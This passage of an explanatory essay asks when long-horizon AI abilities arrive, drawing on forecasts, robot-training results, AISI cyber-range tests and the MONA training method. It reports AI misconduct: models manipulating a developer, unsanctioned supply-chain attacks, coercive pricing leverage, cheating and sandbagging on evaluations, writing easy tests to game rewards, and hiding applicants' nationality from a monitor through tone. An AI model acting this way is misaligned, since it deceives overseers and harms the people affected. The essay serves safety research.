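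| Scenario | Horizon length | Median computation needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ operations | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |

The remaining 35% went to estimates based on other biological comparisons and to the possibility that all of them were too low.

Her main argument for a long horizon was that transformative AI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution seems to have selected for this ability over generations lasting months or years, so it might take that much experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

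She also gave reasons why the horizon might be shorter. People who know which early actions lead to good results later can reward those actions immediately, as parents do with homework. Skills learned on short problems may also carry over to long ones. In one calculation, she spread the training data over timescales from one second to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if 80% of the data goes to the shortest timescale, 80% of the rest to the next, and so on, but 4.4 years if the share is 20% each time.

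These years measure experience at human speed. Cotra noted that a model could get through several years' worth of experience in a few hours of real time, which would help with proving a theorem but not with growing an oak tree.

### How the forecast held up

Cotra's 2020 forecast centred on about 2050, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes as implausibly late. It attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, the discoveries that let developers get the same results with less computation. Cotra had said she had researched this part least. She expected effective computation, which counts gains in both hardware and algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

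Going from GPT-3's 10²³ operations to the medium scenario takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster rate. Faster growth also makes the date depend less on the horizon, because the gap between the short and long scenarios shrinks from 13 years to 7.

Astral Codex Ten also reviews the forecast's critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the biological comparisons and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculations irrelevant, which hadn't happened by 2026. The blogger nostalgebraist thought the model's conclusion mostly followed from its assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, but also questioned the estimate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought progress would be faster and that the model was overconfident because it treated key variables as fixed numbers. The criticisms of algorithmic progress have held up best, but they have little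 bearing on whether long tasks are hard to learn.

Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* describes Cotra's horizon as the size of one data point in training. Astral Codex Ten argues that METR's results rule out the short scenario, because AI can already do tasks that take people hours, but this confuses the horizon with the length of the tasks a trained model can do. A model could learn mostly by predicting the next token and still be able to do a week's work afterwards. Success on week-long tasks therefore wouldn't show that training needed week-long data points, and if anything it would make the short scenario look better.

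The order in which AI gained abilities doesn't match horizon length well. One of Cotra's examples of long-horizon training was a model that spends years of experience trying to prove a theorem or write a novel and gets feedback only on the result. In 2026 AI proved VP ≠ VNP and, working with a mathematician, the Riemann hypothesis. It also completed software projects that would take people months. Cotra put repetitive factory work, such as tying knots and folding, in the same short-horizon class as routine programming, but AI mastered the programming much earlier.

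Cotra's own reasons for expecting shorter horizons explain much of this. Models learned a great deal from short predictions before they attempted long tasks, and tests and provable lemmas split the work into smaller parts. Programming also had far more data than knot-tying. However, Cotra cautioned that short-horizon training might not yet be affordable for every task in that class.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she no longer thought that AI would need to learn as efficiently as people to be transformative. AI that automated AI research might be enough, and code-writing models with short training horizons could do much of that research.

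She revised her views again in early 2026, in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. In January she had predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. She then expected more than 100 hours by December.

Her explanation is that very long projects are often collections of shorter ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the last. But they can divide up a month-long project, and they nearly always divide up one that takes years of work. So if AI can manage 80-hour tasks, a team of agents might make progress on projects of any size.

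Cotra doubts this will work completely. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months. She also suggests that a mathematician who spends a year on one hard conjecture may be doing a task that really is a year long.

### How many checkpoints are enough?

Dividing a long task into more parts is not always better. In *StructRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) varied the number of rewarded subtasks while training a simulated robot on 16 kitchen tasks. The robot's model had already learned from human demonstrations. A language model proposed the subtasks, such as putting chicken in a bowl, and a program checked in the simulator whether the robot had completed them. A subtask earned a reward only if the robot had already done everything that had to come before it.

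| Average rewarded subtasks per task | 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 29 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on all 16 tasks (%) | 40.2 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 50.4 | 46.6 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 37.6 |
| Success on the eight longest (%) | 25.1 | 32.2 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 34.1 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 26.9 |

A single intermediate reward provided more than half of the largest gain. The longest tasks benefited most, but with too many rewards they also lost a larger share of their peak success than the shortest tasks did. With 52 subtasks, the robot earned rewards for small movements, such as bringing the gripper slightly closer to the food, and did worse than with no intermediate rewards.

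The total reward was part of the problem. Finishing a task earned 2 points, and a subtask completed at the demonstrators' usual pace earned 0.3, so five subtasks were worth 1.5 points, less than finishing, while 14 were worth 4.2. When Yin and colleagues kept the 14 subtasks but capped their total reward, success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%, recovering more than half of the loss from the peak. Even so, some of the robots they trained collected the intermediate rewards and then sat idle until time ran out.

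The quality of the signals also mattered. In another test, there were still five subtasks, but nearly all the rewards came slightly earlier, which made them less reliable signs of progress. For example, the robot received one before it had fully grasped a straw. Success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%.

The repeated runs in these two comparisons retested the same trained robots instead of training new ones, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. The simulator also provided the exact position of every object, which a camera in a real kitchen can't always do.

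The training taught the robot little about long tasks in general. Its success rate on 16 long kitchen tasks that weren't part of the reinforcement learning rose from 3.5% to 4.8%. If that is typical, developers would have to build signals for each new long task or train on a much wider variety of long tasks.

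## When would dangerous long-horizon abilities arrive?

Five abilities that could do great harm require long chains of action: breaking into computer networks, automating AI research, operating without human support, making biological weapons, and deceiving people or gathering power over months. Their feedback differs so much that they should arrive at different times if progress signals determine what AI masters first.

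| Ability | Signals on the way | Does a better signal mean closer? | Cost of one signal | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Many | Usually, unless a defender has noticed | Small | Immediate |
| AI research | Many for code, few for direction | Often for code, less often for ideas | Cents to millions of dollars | Minutes to years |
| Operation without support | Steady, such as income | Until a rare disaster | Small | As long as the operation lasts |
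| Biological weapons work | Some | Varies | Days or weeks of laboratory work | Slow, and mostly illegal |
| Long-term deception | Few | Poorly | Possibly the whole attempt | Months or years |

The hypothesis predicts that the abilities will arrive in roughly the order of the rows, with AI research and operation without support close together. The ratings are judgements made after some of the results were in, so they aren't the blind ratings a proper test needs. The hypothesis also compares tasks that are similarly hard for people, and these five abilities aren't. Even a perfect match with the predicted order would therefore be only modest evidence for the hypothesis.

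### Breaking into computer networks

Of the five abilities, breaking into computer systems is the most like opening Simon's defective safe. An intruder usually learns within moments whether an attempt has worked, and each success provides a base for the next attempt. On a simulated network, failures do little harm, and a program can reset it afterwards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds such simulations and calls them cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*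 reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026, finishing it in three of ten attempts.

The Last Ones has weak defences and a route planted for models to find. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

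*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes models that were given only an objective. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The range had no planted clues, but the models still got feedback from their own experiments, because ruling out a wrong idea is a progress signal.

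AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards off. The network was small, nobody responded to alerts, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A pass can also overstate a model's skill if the model cheated, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Human defenders would change the feedback a model gets as well as the difficulty. On The Last Ones, a model isn't penalized for setting off an alert, but a real intruder who sets one off may lose access and have no second chance. If nothing happens, the intruder can't tell whether nobody noticed or someone is quietly watching. Because the feedback is good for getting in but much worse for staying hidden, a model could master breaking in well before it masters avoiding detection.

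### Automating AI research

Some AI research gives excellent feedback. A researcher who wants a small model to train faster can time it, change the code and time it again. But it may take years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. A method that works on small models may also fail on large ones, and testing it on a large model can require a training run that costs millions of dollars.

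Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). Its compilers split a task further if they expected AI to automate its parts at very different times. They warn that forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, and that much research has no clear criterion for success. The ratings are subjective, but they would make the hypothesis fairly easy to test. People who haven't seen these ratings could rate the feedback in each task, and anyone could then compare the two lists.

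Existing benchmarks are less suitable for such a test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that they mainly cover software engineering and barely test generating or choosing research ideas. Models can still get some feedback on choosing ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes outperformed human experts. Published papers record the results of many past ideas, so a model could practise on those without running new experiments, though only on ideas that someone has already tried and scored. Deciding which question deserves a year of work is a different skill, and the weak results on METR's evaluation-design task suggest that models still lack much of it.

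OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is also consistent with a delay. In July 2026, OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none of them reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

According to Chan and colleagues, safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. A safety method can appear to work because the model is hiding its misbehaviour, while failures at arithmetic show up in the score. If AI first automates the research that has good feedback signals, it could speed up the development of dangerous abilities more than the work of controlling them.

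### Operating without human support

An AI system without human support would have to pay for its computing, keep itself running and deal with whatever goes wrong. Its income and costs would give it frequent and fairly reliable feedback on how it was doing, but the worst threats would be rare and might give no warning.

In the Zero Energy results, GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and $429 of model usage, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and $168, which is $10 to $11 an hour for both. A similar agent would have to earn roughly that much to pay for itself at those prices. Earning it may not be the main obstacle, since agents can already complete around two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard. But those agents didn't have to find clients, collect payment or handle complaints.

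The agents on Zero Energy also didn't have to support themselves, because AISI supplied the goal, the computers and access to the model. Other AISI tests examine parts of the ability separately. RepliBench (2025) tests for signs that a model can copy itself, and SandboxEscapeBench (2026) tests whether an agent can break out of its isolated environment. As the 20-step example showed, a model that scores high on each part may still fail to do them all in a row.

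A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, so independent operation is easier to imagine with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. AISI found that on cyber tasks the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview. A forecast should therefore specify whether it means when the first laboratory will have an ability or when anyone will be able to download a model that has it.

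### Biological weapons work

A laboratory experiment can take days or weeks, and more computing power doesn't make cells grow faster. When an experiment fails, the cause may be a bad plan, a contaminated sample or an unsteady hand. Nobody can lawfully test a finished weapon, so work towards one would have to rely on indirect signs of success. If a model had to learn all of this by practice, the ability should arrive late.

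But a model may not need that practice to be dangerous. People have written a great deal about biology, and a model can explain a procedure or suggest what went wrong while a person does the physical work and reports back. DIGIT, summarising an AISI report, says AI systems now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. Slow feedback therefore mainly delays AI systems that could run a laboratory alone, and has less effect on those that make a novice more capable.

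OpenAI's ratings support this distinction. If slow experiments delayed every kind of dangerous help, biology should have reached a high rating well after cybersecurity, but OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 the same rating in both. (The thresholds describe different kinds of harm, so equal ratings don't mean equal skill.)

Some biological work also happens entirely on computers. In October 2026 AISI described a test of whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, practice at programming will partly make up for slow experiments. In a separate study of open-weight protein models, AISI found that filtering the pretraining data was an effective and selective safeguard, though it might not survive further training. Removing data can therefore reduce an ability without changing the task's feedback, which supports the competing explanation that the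 order in which abilities arrive depends on data.

### Long-term deception and the pursuit of power

An AI system trying to hide a goal from its developer for a year would have little chance to practice, because each attempt would take a year and a failed one would probably lead the developer to retrain or withdraw the model. The system would also get poor signals of progress during an attempt, since a developer who seems satisfied may be preparing an investigation.

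One mistake could ruin the whole attempt, so the system would need to be very reliable. With a 1% chance of exposure in each interaction, it would get through 1,000 interactions undetected about once in 23,000 attempts. With a 0.1% chance, it would succeed 37% of the time. Calculations like this support the view that these abilities would arrive late, since reinforcement learning on the full task would almost never produce a success to learn from.

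On the other reading, the ability transfers from other tasks. Negotiation and strategy games reward predicting what others believe and concealing plans, and programming rewards persistence over many steps. A model could learn these skills from good feedback on those tasks and combine them in a deception that nobody trained it to carry out.

Tests in 2026 provide some evidence for this. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a July AISI exercise with seven models and 122 runs. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, and Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a software developer outside the test. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

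Mythos Preview used power more directly in a simulated business. According to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026), it turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off the competitor's supply to control prices. Such simulations also suggest that rehearsal may not have to stay rare, because a program can run through a year of trading in a few hours. But what a model learns in them is useful only to the extent that real competitors and regulators behave like the simulated ones.

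None of these cases required a model to keep up a false story for months. They show manipulation and misuse of leverage within limited tasks, so they are stronger evidence that tactics transfer than that patience and consistency do. Transfer from short tasks to long ones can also be weak. The robot that practised kitchen tasks with intermediate rewards barely improved on long tasks outside its training.

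The lack of a known year-long deception doesn't show that models are incapable of one, since a successful one would be unknown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviours of Mythos Preview emerged only when Anthropic used the model internally under monitoring, and that long-running work was hard to test in advance. Models can clearly carry out short deceptions already. They get little practice at long ones, which is a reason to expect some delay, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

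### Does the predicted order hold?

Network intrusion did arrive early. AISI said its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the level above High. AI research seems to lag where it depends on judgement, as predicted. Biology fits the predicted order only if the ability meant is independent laboratory work. Short-term deception appeared in the same tests as skilled intrusion, which the order doesn't predict.

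Even the early arrival of intrusion may have little to do with the feedback in intrusion itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. From METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The rates are close enough to suggest that models get better at intrusion largely because they get better at software in general. Programming has good feedback too, so the hypothesis could still explain why both improved. But in that case, a forecaster who rated only the feedback in intrusion would have predicted its early arrival correctly while being partly wrong about the cause.

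### Gradual or sudden?

An ability can improve steadily while its score stays at zero. Suppose each of 32 steps has the same independent chance p of success. The chance of completing them all is then p³², and the average number completed before the first failure is p + p² + … + p³². We can estimate p from the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones, and p³² is then the expected rate of full solutions.

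| Model and budget | Average steps | Implied chance per step | Expected full solutions | Actual full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million tokens | 1.7 | 63% | 1 in 3 million | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10 million | 9.8 | 91% | 5% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million | 16 | 95% | 22% | None of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100 million | 22 | 98% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Counting only full solutions would have shown no progress until April 2026, but the average number of steps completed gave more than a year of warning. The simple formula predicts slightly too many full solutions, probably because some steps are much harder than others.

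The dispute about sudden abilities began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks that small models failed and larger ones abruptly began to solve. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often caused the jump. An arithmetic answer with one wrong digit, for example, got no credit. When they measured how far GPT-3's answers were from the correct ones, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tasks occurred under two kinds of score, neither of which gave partial credit.

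Wei answered that people often care about whether an answer is exactly right. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the model's pretraining error fell below a certain level, even with smoother scores. The parity experiments found similar hidden progress beneath a flat score. A smooth measure may exist in such cases, but evaluators can use it only if they know what to measure.

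Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about how predictable an ability is, and the harm from that ability can still appear suddenly. An intruder who completes 16 of 32 steps and then gives up does a company little harm. The rate of completed attacks can rise from almost zero to nearly half while the chance of success at each step rises by only a few percentage points.

Milestones have their own weakness when models must reach them in order. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview initially got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. A later version of the model completed the range in three of ten attempts. When one hard step blocks several easier ones, a small improvement can cause a sudden large gain, much as in Jump.

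An evaluator's compute limit can also create or hide jumps. On The Last Ones, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. AISI reports that changing such limits also changes how fast the best models seem to improve.

Some jumps are probably real. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on attacks against current commercial software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 15% to 30% on medium ones. Some of this rise could still come from all-or-nothing scoring, because each challenge has a definite goal. But the assessment covers many challenges, so a single obstacle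 is less likely to explain the whole rise.

Graded tests give early warning only if the model tries its best. If a model deliberately held back on a cyber range, evaluators would record fewer steps than it could complete. The score would look like ordinary partial progress, and the model's ability would seem to jump when it stopped holding back.

AISI has tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is when a model covertly underperforms on an evaluation. Until evaluators can rule out sandbagging, they should treat a low milestone score as a lower limit on what the model can do.

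### Approving one step at a time

Developers have some control over which long strategies a model learns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later, so a model can learn to set up a trick now that pays off many steps afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method from Google DeepMind that removes this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods reward an action differently:

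ordinary training: reward now + expected reward from later steps

MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval

The overseer judges how useful each action seems for the rest of the task, without waiting to see what happens. The model can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer can see how each step helps.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another if its program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on thorough tests it never saw. With MONA, the reward for passing the tests gave the model no reason to make them easy, and it wrote better programs even though its measured reward was lower.

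The second experiment was about hidden messages. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's job as stable and her debts as low, but when the same teacher was English, it stressed how little disposable income she had. The monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect performance, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

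The third experiment allowed longer strategies. An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. If it blocked the camera with a box, it could push in two boxes and score twice. The agent was more likely to learn this trick when training counted rewards further into the future, and it never learned it under MONA. Less accurate approval made the agent worse at the intended task, though counting a few more steps of future reward could restore performance without bringing back the trick.

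MONA almost by definition earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't optimise for the total. It would also have trouble finding excellent strategies that the overseer can't recognise, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but proved brilliant. And it doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing a program that simply contains the expected answers to its tests. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems.

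A good overseer may be hard to build. In the original results on the camera task, ordinary training led to the trick in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to no tricks and to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, replaced perfect approval with a trained predictor. The best version also produced no tricks, but it achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. Most of this shortfall may come from too little training, since Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

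Experiments with two-step tasks and a tiny grid show that the same task can teach a model different long-run strategies, depending on which rewards count, but they can't show how well MONA would prevent a year-long deception. MONA only stops training from rewarding the deception, so a model could still deceive its overseer if the ability and inclination transferred from other tasks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's character might lead it to pursue tricks that training doesn't directly reward.

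MONA also rules out some of the most useful progress signals. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden messages returned. Process rewards based on sampled continuations, such as VinePPO's, similarly depend on outcomes. Using them to make a long task easier to learn may also make a long-term trick easier to learn.
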